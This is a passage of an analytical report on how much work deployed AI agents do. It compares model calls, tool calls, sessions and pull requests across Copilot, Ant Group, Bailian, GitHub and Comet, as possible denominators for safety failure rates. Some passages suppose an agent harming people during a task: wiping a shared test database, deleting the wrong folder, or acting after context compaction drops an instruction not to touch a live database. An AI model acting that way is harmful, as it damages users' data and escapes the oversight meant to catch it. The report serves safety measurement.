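That average is probably too high for a typical day's users. The researchers selected the coding sessions on 30 June 2026 and kept their complete histories, which span 34 days. If they picked sessions that were active on that date, those that stayed open for weeks were more likely to be included (length bias).

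Ant Group's platform is for general work, including coding, data analysis, office tasks and automated operations. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-week sample from the platform, with 11.69 million model calls in 948,400 sessions. They divide sessions into tasks, each with one goal. A task is roughly a turn, although the agent can stop partway through to ask the user something.

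The median task takes two model calls. Tasks with a single model call make up 52.6% of all tasks but only 15.3% of calls, which implies an average of about 3.4 calls per task. The median session also has two model calls, but 5% of sessions reach 76 and 1% reach 250.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled tests of ten agent applications, from a simple document-search pipeline to agents that carry out machine-learning research. The 4,641 requests led to 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls, or 14 and 25 per request. These are higher than any production average per turn, as expected, because the researchers chose the tasks. Benchmark requests are complete jobs, such as fixing a reported bug in a large project, and don't include quick follow-up questions.

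TraceLab, a public collection much smaller than these companies' own, contains 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. Zheng and colleagues count 357,200 model calls in it over about eight months, or about 84 per session. The developers averaged almost a hundred sessions each, so a few people's habits could easily account for the difference from Copilot.

| System | Model calls per turn, mean | Model calls per session, median | Model calls per session, mean | Long sessions |
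|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 6.6 to 8.0 | 15 | 41 to 56 | 10% exceed 100 |
| Microsoft 365 Deep Research | 9.4 | 13 | 25 | 1% exceed 160 |
| Microsoft 365 Enterprise Chat | 2.5 | 3 | 5.7 | 1% exceed 52 |
| Microsoft 365 Enterprise Assistant | – | 1 | 9.2 | 10% exceed 28 |
| Microsoft 365 Coding Agent (tool calls, not model calls) | – | 10 | 116 | – |
| Ant Group | 3.4 per task | 2 | 12 | 1% exceed 250 |
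| TraceLab | – | – | 84 | – |
| Controlled tests by Chang and colleagues | 14 per request | – | – | – |

Most of the session means in the table are totals divided by sessions, which can overstate the mean if some calls are not linked to a counted session. Enterprise Chat has 104 million model calls and 13.2 million sessions, or 7.9 calls per session, but only 75.2 million of those calls carry a session identifier, so the correct figure is 5.7. At Ant Group, dividing 11.69 million calls by 1.42 million tasks gives 8.2 calls per task, more than twice the 3.4 calculated from the shares. Many of the calls may not belong to any task that the researchers could identify. For tool calls, the researchers say that the platform-wide counts and the counts by task cover different populations.

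The table has no row for Bailian, Alibaba's service for running language models, because the published analysis measures its sessions in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For *SMETRIC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded requests to two Bailian clusters between 10:00 and 12:00 on 29 May 2026, both serving a commercial coding agent. They call each request in a session a "turn", so a turn is a single model call. Agents sent most of the requests and people the rest.

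Wang and colleagues also explain why some companies would find it hard to report exposure in sessions. A company that only supplies the model receives each request with the full conversation attached but no session identifier, and corporate customers may send everything through a proxy that hides who sent each request. The researchers had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards by matching requests. The maker of the agent, such as GitHub, can log sessions, turns and tool calls directly. A model supplier with a per-session safety target may therefore depend on its customers for the number of sessions.

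### Where the calls come from

The loop itself accounts for much of the fan-out, since a job with seven consecutive steps takes about eight model calls. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot's turns into six groups by tools, length and other characteristics. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying each group's share of turns by its median number of model calls.

| Kind of turn | Share of turns | Median model calls | Estimated share of all model calls |
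|---|---|---|---|
| Long exploration, mostly reading files | 30.5% | 9 | 33% |
| Reply without any tools | 20.2% | 1 | 2% |
| Reading, editing and building | 19.0% | 5 | 11% |
| Other short cycles, mostly reading | 13.2% | 4 | 6% |
| Long loops with repeated tool failures | 9.1% | 36 | 40% |
| Long loops of terminal commands | 8.1% | 7 | 7% |

Using medians instead of averages could distort any single row, but the groups together come to 8.3 model calls per turn, close to the 8.0 calculated from the weekly totals.

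Fewer than one in ten turns involve retries after a failure, but these turns may produce two-fifths of all model calls. Liu and colleagues show the timeline of one such turn, in which the agent built the program, looked up the errors, edited a file and built it again. A terminal command failed along the way, and the agent kept diagnosing and correcting until it had made 36 model calls and 35 tool calls. An agent can retry like this by itself, whereas a chatbot whose request fails returns an error and waits for the user to try again.

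Fixing the tools would not necessarily remove 40% of the calls, because some of the turns with tool failures would have been long anyway. A turn with 36 model calls has many more chances for a tool to fail than a turn with five, and difficult jobs are likely to be both long and full of errors.

The 9.1% is the share of turns that fall in one group, not the share in which any tool fails. The least reliable tools, which include terminal commands and builds, succeed roughly 73% of the time, so many ordinary turns must also contain a failed call. These failures are seldom harmful. In the bug fix, the first test run failed because the bug was still there, which was useful information.

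Retries, like repeated file reads, can lower the failure rate per action by adding to the number of actions. Unless the operator counts retries separately, an agent might look safer per call only because a build server became unreliable and caused more retries.

Parallel tool calls add much less. Copilot's agent can request several tools in one model call, but 93% of its batches contain only one tool call. The other batches have a median of two calls, though the largest had 108. Most of the parallel calls only read something, since an agent usually has to edit files and run commands in order.

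In the weekly totals, at most 665.4 million model calls can have requested tools, because every turn ends with a model call that requests none. Those calls led to 774.7 million tool calls, an average of at least 1.16 each, so some must have requested a batch. Liu and colleagues stress that the ratio of model calls to tool calls is almost exactly one to one, and they call the coupling strict. The totals suggest that this ratio arises because the extra tool calls from batches roughly offset the extra model calls for final replies. Chang and colleagues measured 1.8 tool calls per model call in controlled tests, so one count may not be a safe substitute for the other with a different agent.

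Subagents are harder to measure. At Ant Group, 1.7% of tool calls launch one, according to Zheng and colleagues. Branching, where several lines of work continue from the same point, occurs in 1.63% of tasks. Those tasks have a median of 10 model calls, compared with 4 for tasks that run in a single line, and they account for 7.04% of all calls. Only 0.225% of pairs of branches that start from the same point overlap in time, so an operator can't identify fan-out by looking for simultaneous requests.

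The evidence for Bailian is only indirect. To save work, Bailian's servers store text they have processed and reuse it when it appears in a later request. Wang and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the reused text came from the same session. Another 18% to 20% was the standard instructions that an agent product sends at the start of every session. Much of the rest was context that an agent had passed to its subagents, each of which appears in the data as a separate session. An agent that launches ten subagents would therefore count as eleven sessions at Bailian, but as one session with ten unusually large tool calls under the definitions used for Copilot's bug fix.

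A language model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a session approaches that limit, the agent makes an extra model call to summarise or drop older material. This is called context compaction, and it makes long sessions possible. Compaction occurs in only 0.5% of calls, so it directly adds very few. But Liu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 7.8% of Copilot sessions, and those sessions contain 37.1% of all model calls and 38.9% of all tool calls. Most of these sessions compact once, but extreme cases do so up to 40 times.

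The median compaction removes 72.8% of the prompt. If the developer told the agent earlier not to touch the live database and the summary omits this, every later call in the session runs without that instruction. This could plausibly cause clustered failures, but call counts can't show whether it happens.

Some model calls are also used for supervision. Chang and colleagues describe a "control-plane tax" on agents, which includes auxiliary model calls and the text used for tool descriptions and safety checks. An operator that adds a second model to check every command could double its model calls, but it would be odd to report this as doubled exposure. Tool calls are the better unit here because the checks don't act on anything.

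### Tasks that nobody asked for at the time

At Ant Group, 35.8% of tasks start without a user making a request at that moment, which Zheng and colleagues call agent-triggered. Many of these tasks repeat the same job on a schedule or whenever some event occurs. Of the recurring tasks, 88.3% belong to groups that typically run at least once every half-hour.

Automated tasks and tasks that a user starts both have a median of two model calls, but the 99th percentile is 16 calls for automated tasks and 39 for user-started ones. Automated tasks also finish sooner, after a median of 7.6 seconds compared with 21.1. They therefore probably account for a smaller share of model calls than of tasks. Sessions that contain only user-started tasks make 61% of all calls, so the remaining 39% come from sessions with at least one automated task.

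A failure rate per user request leaves these automated tasks out of the denominator, but any harm they cause would still appear in the numerator. Automated tasks are also more likely to run when no one is watching, because they are spread much more evenly around the clock than people's tasks, which follow the working day. Total traffic on weekday nights drops to 17.6% of its daytime level, so automation must account for a larger share of night traffic. For oversight, an operator might want to count automated and user-started tasks separately, even though their tool calls could be identical.

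### A few sessions make most of the calls

The busiest 5% of Ant Group's sessions make 56.1% of its model calls, and the busiest 10% make 67.9%. Sessions in the top 5% average 138 calls each, while the rest average fewer than six. Sessions with only user-started tasks make 80.1% of the calls in the top 5%, so the busiest sessions on this platform mostly come from people who keep returning with new tasks, rather than from agents running unattended.

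Tool calls are similarly concentrated in Copilot. The 7.8% of sessions with a compaction contain 38.9% of the tool calls, five times their share of sessions. They average about 217 tool calls if the mean for all sessions is 43.6, or 286 if it is 57. The other 92% average between 29 and 38.

At Bailian, the top quarter of sessions account for more than 80% of the tokens. But token counts exaggerate how concentrated actions are, because prompts usually grow as a session goes on. Copilot's compacted sessions, for example, account for 44.2% of the tokens but 37.1% of the model calls. A two-hour recording also cuts off any session that began before it or continued after it.

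Some users also account for far more calls than others. In the Copilot week, the median user had 11 turns and one in ten had 74 or more. Liu and colleagues distinguish five types of user. The type with the longest loops, 9.2% of users, has a median of 20 tool calls per turn but only 6 turns in the week, or roughly 120 calls. Another type, 30.4% of users, has a median of only 6.2 tool calls per turn but 50 turns, or roughly 310 calls. Multiplying medians is crude, but the gap is wide. The second group is also about three times as large, so developers who make many modest requests probably generate far more of Copilot's exposure than those who hand over big jobs.

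At Ant Group, a test limited to sessions below the 95th percentile would exclude more than half of all model calls and miss any failures that occur only after a compaction. A company that wants a result for its agent's average action can choose test sessions in proportion to the number of calls they contain.

### Hundreds of calls per request

One request seldom sets off hundreds of calls, although writers on agents often say that it can, and Bolin makes a similar remark about Codex. Copilot's median turn has three or four tool calls, and nine turns in ten have no more than 21. At Ant Group, 99% of user-started tasks use at most 39 model calls, and even among the few tasks that branch, the 99th percentile is only 63. Even the turns in which Copilot's tools repeatedly fail have a median of only 36 model calls, though that is many times the normal number.

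The claim of "hundreds of calls" is more reasonable for sessions. One in ten Copilot sessions exceeds 100 model calls, as does at least one in a hundred for both Deep Research and Ant Group. These sessions contain a disproportionate share of all calls, so "hundreds of calls" fairly describes the sessions in which much of an agent's work happens. But multiplying the number of user requests by a hundred or more would greatly overestimate the number of tool calls. For Copilot's 95.1 million turns, it would give at least 9.5 billion tool calls, twelve times the actual number.

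These distributions may change quickly. Liu and colleagues saw consistent results from January to June 2026, but noted that new tools and models appear weekly. A more capable model might finish a job in fewer steps, or its users might give it bigger jobs. Because calls per request may not stay constant or grow steadily, an operator that reports exposure in sessions should recalculate the conversion to tool calls for each period.

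### Content, harm and the size of the sample

Telemetry of this kind does not record what a call did. To protect users, Liu and colleagues collected no prompts, source code, model outputs or tool arguments. They know that an agent ran a terminal command and how long it took, but a command that lists files looks the same in their data as one that deletes them. The tool's name partly indicates what a call did, and attempts to classify calls by their consequences rely on it. The logs from public GitHub projects in *AgentLogs* include more of this detail but cover far fewer runs.

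The telemetry also doesn't record harm. The success or failure status of a Copilot tool call shows only whether the tool worked, so if an agent deletes the wrong folder without an error message, the log will record a success. Liu and colleagues say that without content they can't relate resource use to the quality of the result. The telemetry therefore has no count of harms to divide by its 774.7 million tool calls, and using an incident count from another source would mix different products, periods and reporting rules.

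It is also unclear from the logs which calls should count as separate opportunities. Chang and colleagues examined 373,678 search queries from an agentic-search product in production. Of the distinct queries, 27% occurred more than once, and these made up 67.3% of all calls to the search service. In a second product, repeated addresses accounted for 64% of 4,389 web fetches. An operator that stored the results could avoid many of these calls and might then report a much lower exposure. But an agent that receives a stored result still has to interpret it and decide what to do next, in a different session and for a different user. Counting the model's requests for a search, whether or not they reach the search service, avoids this problem.

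Outsiders can't work out the total volume of any of the three large operators from what has been published. Liu and colleagues don't disclose what fraction of Copilot's traffic they sampled, and they cover only the United States and two editors, so the 774.7 million tool calls they report are a lower limit on Copilot's exposure for one week. Zheng and colleagues withhold Ant Group's total workload for confidentiality, and Wang and colleagues withhold Bailian's request rate for the same reason. The ratios, such as tool calls per turn, are still useful to a company that has a similar product and knows its own number of turns.

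## Pull requests and session logs on public GitHub

Operators keep the total volume of their agents' work private, but much of what coding agents produce ends up on GitHub. Anyone can search the site's public repositories, which hold the files and history of software projects. Outsiders can count the pull requests that agents open there and, for GitHub's own Copilot agent, read logs of the commands behind them. An agent may take many actions to produce one pull request, so an analyst who wants to estimate exposure from pull requests needs both a reliable count of them and an estimate of how many tool calls each one took.

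### GitHub's own counts

GitHub has reported more than 1 million pull requests from Copilot's agent between May and September 2025. All agents together accounted for about 4 million pull requests in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), a Turkish news item relaying reporting by The Information. The online publication Every gives the same March figure in its notes to an interview with Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer.

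GitHub's annual Octoverse report, published on 28 October 2026, gives a far higher number for September. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of the report, puts the number of pull requests that began as an agent's draft at 110 million that month, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%, so the total must have grown to about two and a half times its March level. Up to 165 million of September's pull requests had no detected agent. Agents may have written some of those too, because GitHub's category is "not detected", so even GitHub depends partly on signals that an agent can fail to leave.

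Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has published a much lower figure. According to ETN's *Microsoftin data*, a Finnish news report, agent-related pull requests rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months. The report also gives 380 million pushes (uploads of code) for the first quarter of 2026, whereas Octoverse gives 17.9 billion for the year to September, an average of about 4.5 billion per quarter. Microsoft may have counted only public repositories, which would help explain both gaps.

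Commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a pull request, are even harder to compare over time. In an April 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Daigle wrote that GitHub had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion in 2026, which would be fourteenfold growth. The Octoverse table in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) shows less than threefold growth, from 12.9 billion commits in 2025 to 34.3 billion in 2026, so the two series evidently count different things.

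The monthly figures have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) gives 1.4 billion commits for April 2026, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. For these to fit an annual total of 34.3 billion, May, June and July would probably need to have been much busier than August.

Counts of merged pull requests, those whose proposed changes were added to the project, are more consistent. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported an average of 43.2 million merges a month, or 518 million a year, and the later table lists 538 million for the same year. The figure for 2026 is 1.3 billion.

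### How outsiders recognise an agent

Outsiders have to infer which pull requests came from agents. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, list the traces that agents leave:

- Some agents work through their own GitHub account, as ordinary bots do.
- Some add a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message, that names the agent as co-author.
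- Some put their name in the branch, the separate copy of the code where they make their changes, or attach a label to the pull request.
- Many rely on instruction files with standard names, such as CLAUDE.md, which developers often store in the repository.

Searches for agent pull requests usually use one signal per agent. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) identified pull requests from Codex and Copilot by branch names beginning with "codex/" or "copilot/", and those from Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin by the agents' accounts. For Claude Code, they searched for phrases such as "Generated with Claude Code". Codex alone had about 1.1 million pull requests between June and August 2025.

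Many researchers use *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests made by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code up to 1 August 2025. The pull requests come from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers. Only 33,596 (3.6%) come from repositories with more than 100 stars, which are bookmarks that users give to projects they like. Studies often include only these repositories to avoid toy projects, which excludes nearly all of the pull requests.

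A later version of AIDev contains 2.7 million pull requests up to November 2025. GitHub counted about 4 million for September 2025 alone. Much of the difference is probably due to private repositories, which outside searches can't reach.

### How many projects use agents

Robbes and colleagues have also measured adoption, the share of projects with any trace of an agent. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), they examined 128,018 projects as of 21 February 2026. They found agent files in 12.08% of the projects and agent-marked commits in 11.51% of the rest. Together, these give their lower estimate of adoption, 22.20%, and their upper estimate is 28.66%.

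The upper estimate corrects for projects that hide their traces. In the team's newer figures, from April 2026, 18,768 projects had agent files or instructions to keep such files out of the repository. Of these, 64.66% also had agent-marked commits, so a search of commits alone would have missed over a third of them. Another 15,015 projects had marked commits but no files. If a search of commits misses the same share of projects without files, about 23,200 such projects used agents (15,015 ÷ 0.6466). Using 23,200 instead of 15,015 raises the estimated adoption rate from 26.46% to 32.89%.

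Adoption is much higher in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) applied the same method to 12,794 projects started since the end of August 2025 and estimated adoption at 71.83% to 76.15%. Agents had helped with more than a fifth of commits in 41.2% of the new projects classified by commits. But 23% of those projects had no marked commits, and the researchers suspect that some of these had hidden agent use.

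Adoption rates can't serve as exposure figures, because they count a project with one agent commit the same as one with ten thousand. They are useful here for estimating how much a search misses, but that estimate covers only projects that leave some trace. A developer who deletes every marker and keeps the instruction files elsewhere doesn't appear in either estimate.

### Why the counts are fragile

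Developers can easily hide an agent's involvement. Claude Code has a setting that removes its traces from commits, and Codex lets users change the prefix of its branches. Robbes and colleagues have seen instruction files with a rule against the agent signing its commits. Developers can also erase the evidence by accident, because a squash merge combines all the commits of a pull request into one and can delete the co-author lines.

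The research firm Amplifying tracks 34 coding agents, and 12 of them leave no public signal it can detect, according to its *Methodology*. One of these is Gemini CLI, which developers run on their own machines. Products that sign their work by default therefore look much bigger than equally popular products that do not.

Outsiders' totals are better read as lower limits, because the errors are mostly omissions. Amplifying cites manual checks by Robbes and colleagues that found only 0.25% to 2% false positives, depending on the type of trace. In late October 2026, the six main agents in Amplifying's data had about 2.1 million public pull requests a week, or roughly 9 million a month. That is a twelfth of the number GitHub reported for September.

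Even as lower limits, the counts are noisy. Amplifying calls its figures exact when an agent works through its own bot or workflow, and estimates when the agent only identifies itself in text. Estimates in the millions can vary by 30% to 40% from one measurement to the next, and larger swings also occur. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) lists 11.5 million Claude Code commits for the week to 25 October, but the firm's November report lists 3 million for the following week, although pull requests stayed at 1.6 million in both weeks.

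### Sudden drops in one tracker

Amplifying has published several editions of its report *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). The table gives the number of public pull requests in the latest week covered by each of three editions.

| Agent | August edition (week of 17 August) | November edition (week of 26 October) | December edition (week of 23 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 514,000 | 1.6 million | 1.9 million |
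| Codex | 172,000 | 318,000 | 286,000 |
| Cursor | 89,205 | 119,000 | 107,000 |
| Jules | 22,843 | 23,134 | 9 |
| Copilot agent | 13,954 | 12,025 | 170 |
| Devin | 7,845 | 10,623 | 14,774 |

Claude Code's count more than tripled in ten weeks. GitHub's own figures also rose steeply in 2026, so much of this growth may be real. But all three editions of the reports give Claude Code the same all-time total of 4.2 million pull requests, which is clearly an error, because even August's weekly rate would have added 7 million by late November. Amplifying kept updating the commit total, so the number of commits per pull request appears to rise from 25 to 45. Any failure rate per pull request based on the same pull request total would be wrong in the same way.

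The count for Copilot's agent fell in two stages, which probably have different causes. It dropped from 43,000 a week in early May 2026 to 13,954 in mid-August, or by 68%. This decline seems to reflect lower use, because independent sources also show declines. In the AgentLogs dataset, which draws on GitHub's own task records instead of markers, daily runs of the agent fell by 72% between early April and September. In a survey by the software company JetBrains (2026), the share of developers using Copilot fell from 29% to 21% in a year, but this is weaker evidence because it covers the whole product and not just the agent.

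Neither source rules out growth in private repositories. @IT, citing Octoverse, reports that use of Copilot's cloud agent grew by 230% in a year. Public activity could have fallen since the spring while companies used the agent more in private repositories.

The second stage is less likely to reflect a fall in use. Between the November and December editions, Copilot's count dropped by 99% and Jules's by almost 100%. For use to have fallen that much, two rival companies would have had to lose nearly all their public users in the same four weeks, while Devin grew by 39%. A change in how the agents identify themselves, or in how the tracker searches for them, is a more likely explanation. Amplifying notes an earlier case in November 2025, when the retirement of a signal briefly made Codex look absent until the firm found a replacement.

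This explanation is unproven. Amplifying gives no cause for the December figures and still includes older text that describes Copilot's decline as real and Jules as a rising product. AgentLogs ends on 29 September, too early to settle the matter. The 170 and the 9 are not reliable measures of exposure until someone checks GitHub's task records for November.

### Inside AgentLogs

AgentLogs covers both agents' output and the work behind it. GitHub runs coding agents on its own servers and displays the log of every run for public repositories. Richards and colleagues collected logs covering 11 May 2025 to 29 September 2026 from repositories with at least 10 stars. They found agent activity in 40,565 repositories, or 2.18% of those they checked.

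The dataset contains 635,886 runs (labeled "sessions"), which belong to 363,624 tasks and are linked to 317,878 pull requests. The agents made 28,487,431 tool calls, an average of 45.6 per run with a log. That is six times the average for a Copilot turn in an editor, probably because developers use the cloud agent for whole jobs and the editor for many smaller requests.

| Type of tool call | Share | Approximate number |
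|---|---|---|
| Viewing, searching and editing files | 39.9% | 11.4 million |
| Shell commands | 37.4% | 10.7 million |
| Set-up and progress reports | 14.2% | 4.0 million |
| Operations on GitHub, such as commenting and reading issues | 3.8% | 1.1 million |
| Code review and scanning | 2.1% | 0.6 million |
| Other, including subagents, planning, memory and browsing | 2.6% | 0.7 million |

Shell commands are the hardest group to interpret. The logs contain few GitHub operations, but some are messages that other people may read. Unlike Copilot's telemetry, the logs include the arguments of every call, so researchers could separate harmless calls from consequential ones.

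Developers started 49.5% of the runs from a pull request, most often by mentioning the agent in a comment (29.5%). They started 19.2% by typing a prompt, mostly on GitHub's website, and 18% by assigning an issue (a written report of a bug or a request). Automation started 1.9% after a failed workflow and 0.3% after a security, quality or coverage alert.

These records are exact, but what they count has changed at least once. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 runs were requests for a code review, which hardly appear at any other time. Richards and colleagues think GitHub briefly recorded reviews as agent runs. Someone who saw only the totals could have mistaken this for a surge in use. Without the reviews, runs peaked at about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 a day by September.

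### About 90 tool calls per pull request

Dividing 28,487,431 tool calls by 317,878 pull requests gives 89.6 calls per pull request. Each pull request has exactly two runs on average, so this figure is about twice the number of calls per run. Without the set-up and progress calls, this figure would be 77.

The figure of 90 tool calls per pull request includes calls from code reviews and from tasks that ended without a pull request. The dataset has 45,746 more tasks than pull requests, and a task typically works on one pull request at most, so perhaps one task in eight ended without any. But the figure leaves out the tool calls from about 11,000 runs that have no log.

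The 317,878 pull requests in the dataset include every one that an agent worked on, not only those that agents opened. A developer can open a pull request and then ask an agent for a small change. The ratio for pull requests that an agent handled from start to finish could be higher.

The number of steps per pull request also varies widely around the average. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 7,581 pull requests that Copilot's agent opened after a developer assigned it an issue. The study counted iterations, each a step of reasoning followed by zero or more actions. The median pull request took 44 iterations, and the middle half took between 30 and 69. Pull requests where a developer asked for further work had a median of 72, compared with 33 for the others. An iteration can contain several tool calls, so these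 figures are compatible with an average of 90 calls.

An estimate of 9.9 billion tool calls in September, made by multiplying GitHub's 110 million agent pull requests by 90, would be little better than a guess. Copilot's agent made 98.8% of the recorded runs in AgentLogs. All the recorded runs were in public repositories with at least 10 stars, while Popescu and colleagues found most agent pull requests in repositories with very few stars. A developer who runs Claude Code locally may also spend days and many sessions on one pull request, or use the agent only to write the pull request's description.

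### Opened and merged pull requests

The number of pull requests an agent opens depends partly on when it opens them. Copilot opens a draft early and revises it in public, while Codex does more of the work privately first. By 20 October 2025, according to Robbes and colleagues, developers had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of Copilot's. Excluding drafts raised Copilot's rate to 93.1%. A failure rate per opened pull request would favour Copilot merely because it opens them earlier.

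Counting only merged pull requests avoids some of this distortion but leaves out much of the activity. In the sample that Sohail and colleagues studied, developers merged 69% of pull requests and closed 31% without merging. Unmerged pull requests took a median of 45 iterations and merged ones 43, so the agent had about as many chances to do harm in either case. If ten of the merged changes had contained a security flaw, the rate would be one in 758 opened pull requests or one in 523 merged ones.

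One task can also produce several pull requests. Sohail and colleagues describe a developer who assigned the same issue to Copilot three times. The agent opened a new pull request each time and made the same naming mistake in all three, and the developer merged the last one. This counts as three pull requests opened, one pull request merged and one task completed.

The gap between agent pull requests opened and merged may be closing. In February 2026, developers merged 83% of agent pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those without a detected agent, according to GitHub's figures in @IT. By September, the rate for agents had risen to 90%, while the rate for the others had not changed. The merge rate doesn't show whether agents improved or developers became less strict.

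### Whether a merge means that somebody checked

The best reason to count pull requests is that each one gives a person the chance to stop a bad change. It is less clear how often people do this. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 agent pull requests by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed changes to it. The share is close to 90% if it includes cases where one person reviewed the work without changing it.

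Amplifying used a stricter definition, which requires a human reviewer other than the pull request's author. Only 44% of the 268 merged agent pull requests in its sample met this definition. The sample came from repositories that belong to organisations or have at least ten stars. The two findings are compatible if many developers check work they requested themselves. But the evidence does not support an operator counting every merge as a successful human check.

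Sohail and colleagues found that 58% of Copilot's pull requests had no human intervention, meaning that no developer's comment sent the agent back to work. Developers may still have reviewed these pull requests. Of those merged without such a comment, 38% contained further commits by the developer, who had evidently read the code and chosen to finish it personally.

### The pull request as an exposure unit

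Merged pull requests are a sensible unit of exposure for harms that reach users through code, such as security flaws. They are discrete, and investigators can inspect them later to trace a flaw to a particular change. Unmerged pull requests still carry some risk, because a new commit can start automated tests that run the code before anyone approves it.

The pull request is a poor unit of exposure for harms that occur while the agent works. An agent could wipe a shared test database while fixing a bug, then open a pull request with a correct fix. The harm would come from one of the 90 or so tool calls, and the changed lines would not show it. If the agent wiped the database and then gave up, there would be no pull request to count. The number of runs is a better denominator for these cases, and GitHub's task records include the runs that ended in an error.

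## Company counts of computer-use sessions and agent actions

Pull requests and GitHub's logs cover only programming. Other agents click and type in a web browser or across a whole desktop to do jobs such as booking a flight or filing an expense claim. Their makers have mostly published numbers of users, which don't show how often the agents acted. Salesforce, which sells business software, has published a figure in the billions that seems closer to a count of actions, but the company defines the unit itself.

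### Comet's agentic queries

The most detailed public data come from Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the search company Perplexity. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of queries that millions of desktop users made between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Five of the six authors work at Perplexity.

The study's unit is the agentic query, a request that leads the agent to take control of the browser or act in another application, such as an email program. Each query is roughly one turn. Web searches don't qualify, because they change nothing outside the agent. The hundreds of millions of queries in the study also include ordinary questions, and it gives no total for the agentic ones. It charts agentic queries per million inhabitants for the 100 countries with the most agent users, so outsiders could make a rough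 estimate by reading values off the chart and multiplying by population.

The study excludes business customers and anyone browsing in private mode. It also leaves out the rare queries that set off more than one call, to keep the user's intent clear. Each remaining query could still have led to many actions, because a "call" here probably means handing the browser to the agent for a whole job, and a job such as booking a flight takes more than one click. The study doesn't report how many clicks came after the handover.

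The results show why it is hard to estimate the number of queries from the number of users. The average user in the first group to get Comet, in July, made nine times as many agentic queries as the average user who got access when it opened to everyone on 2 October. The early group had about five times as long to make them, so the daily difference may be closer to twofold. Half of all agentic queries came in the last three weeks of a fifteen-week period.

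Comet uses a classifier, a small model that sorts queries, to decide when the agent should control the browser. In Perplexity's validation, about one in ten of the queries the classifier selected did not need an agent. Those queries still belong in an exposure count because the agent takes control of the browser whether or not the user wanted it to.

### ChatGPT agent and other products

The public figures for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, are press reports of user numbers. The Information reported a peak of four million weekly users around the launch, or about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying weekly users. The number fell below one million within months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*. If an active user is someone who ran the agent at least once that week, the peak implies at least four million sessions a week, but the total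 could have been twenty million because user counts don't show how often each person ran the agent.

In July 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported a newer OpenAI figure of 10 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined. According to the article, this is a company estimate of users, not of the number of agents they ran. The figure also combines coding with office work, and more than a million people use Codex itself for jobs outside software.

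A search found no separate figures for Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI released before ChatGPT agent. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents by their behaviour, compares seven products, including OpenAI's Atlas browser and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. It lists how many users each product has, which doesn't measure sessions or actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have published session counts for Atlas, Claude and Gemini, but the comparison in this section doesn't cover them.

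*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study in which the Claude, Gemini and Perplexity browser agents filled in online surveys, notes that quotas and subscription costs limit how much work anyone can give these agents. A user with a tight quota adds less exposure than one without, and a count of users doesn't show the difference.

Even equal numbers of sessions would not mean equal exposure. ChatGPT agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet continues on its own once a user starts it, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents. Some of the purchases ChatGPT agent proposes will therefore never go through.

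### What one step is

Without session logs, the only way to convert a count of requests into a count of actions is to use a ratio from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The best-known desktop benchmark is OSWorld. Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 longer tasks and reports how many steps agents took.

In these tests, the agent's software sends the model a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click, a keyboard shortcut or a terminal command. The software carries it out, pauses for three seconds and takes another screenshot. Each round is a step. Clicks made up 27.4% of the agents' actions, terminal commands 24.7%, keyboard shortcuts 14.0% and waiting 13.9%. An action count therefore includes waits, which do nothing, along with terminal commands, which can delete a folder in a single action.

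Typing is also awkward to count. A person who fills in a form presses hundreds of keys, but *A Penny for Your Prompts* reports that Perplexity's agent pastes its text. A website that counted keystrokes would therefore miss most of the agent's work.

The number of steps and the number of tool calls can move in opposite directions. Some agents can make only one tool call per step, while others can send a batch of several before they receive the next screenshot. The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which always batches.

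| Model and setting | Steps per task | Tool calls per task | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, one call per step | 190.5 | 190.5 | 18.5% |
| Opus 4.8, batched | 103 | 481.8 | 20.6% |
| Opus 4.7, one call per step | 318.4 | 318.4 | 13.9% |
| Opus 4.7, batched | 160.7 | 597.1 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 95.2 | 149.8 | 13.0% |

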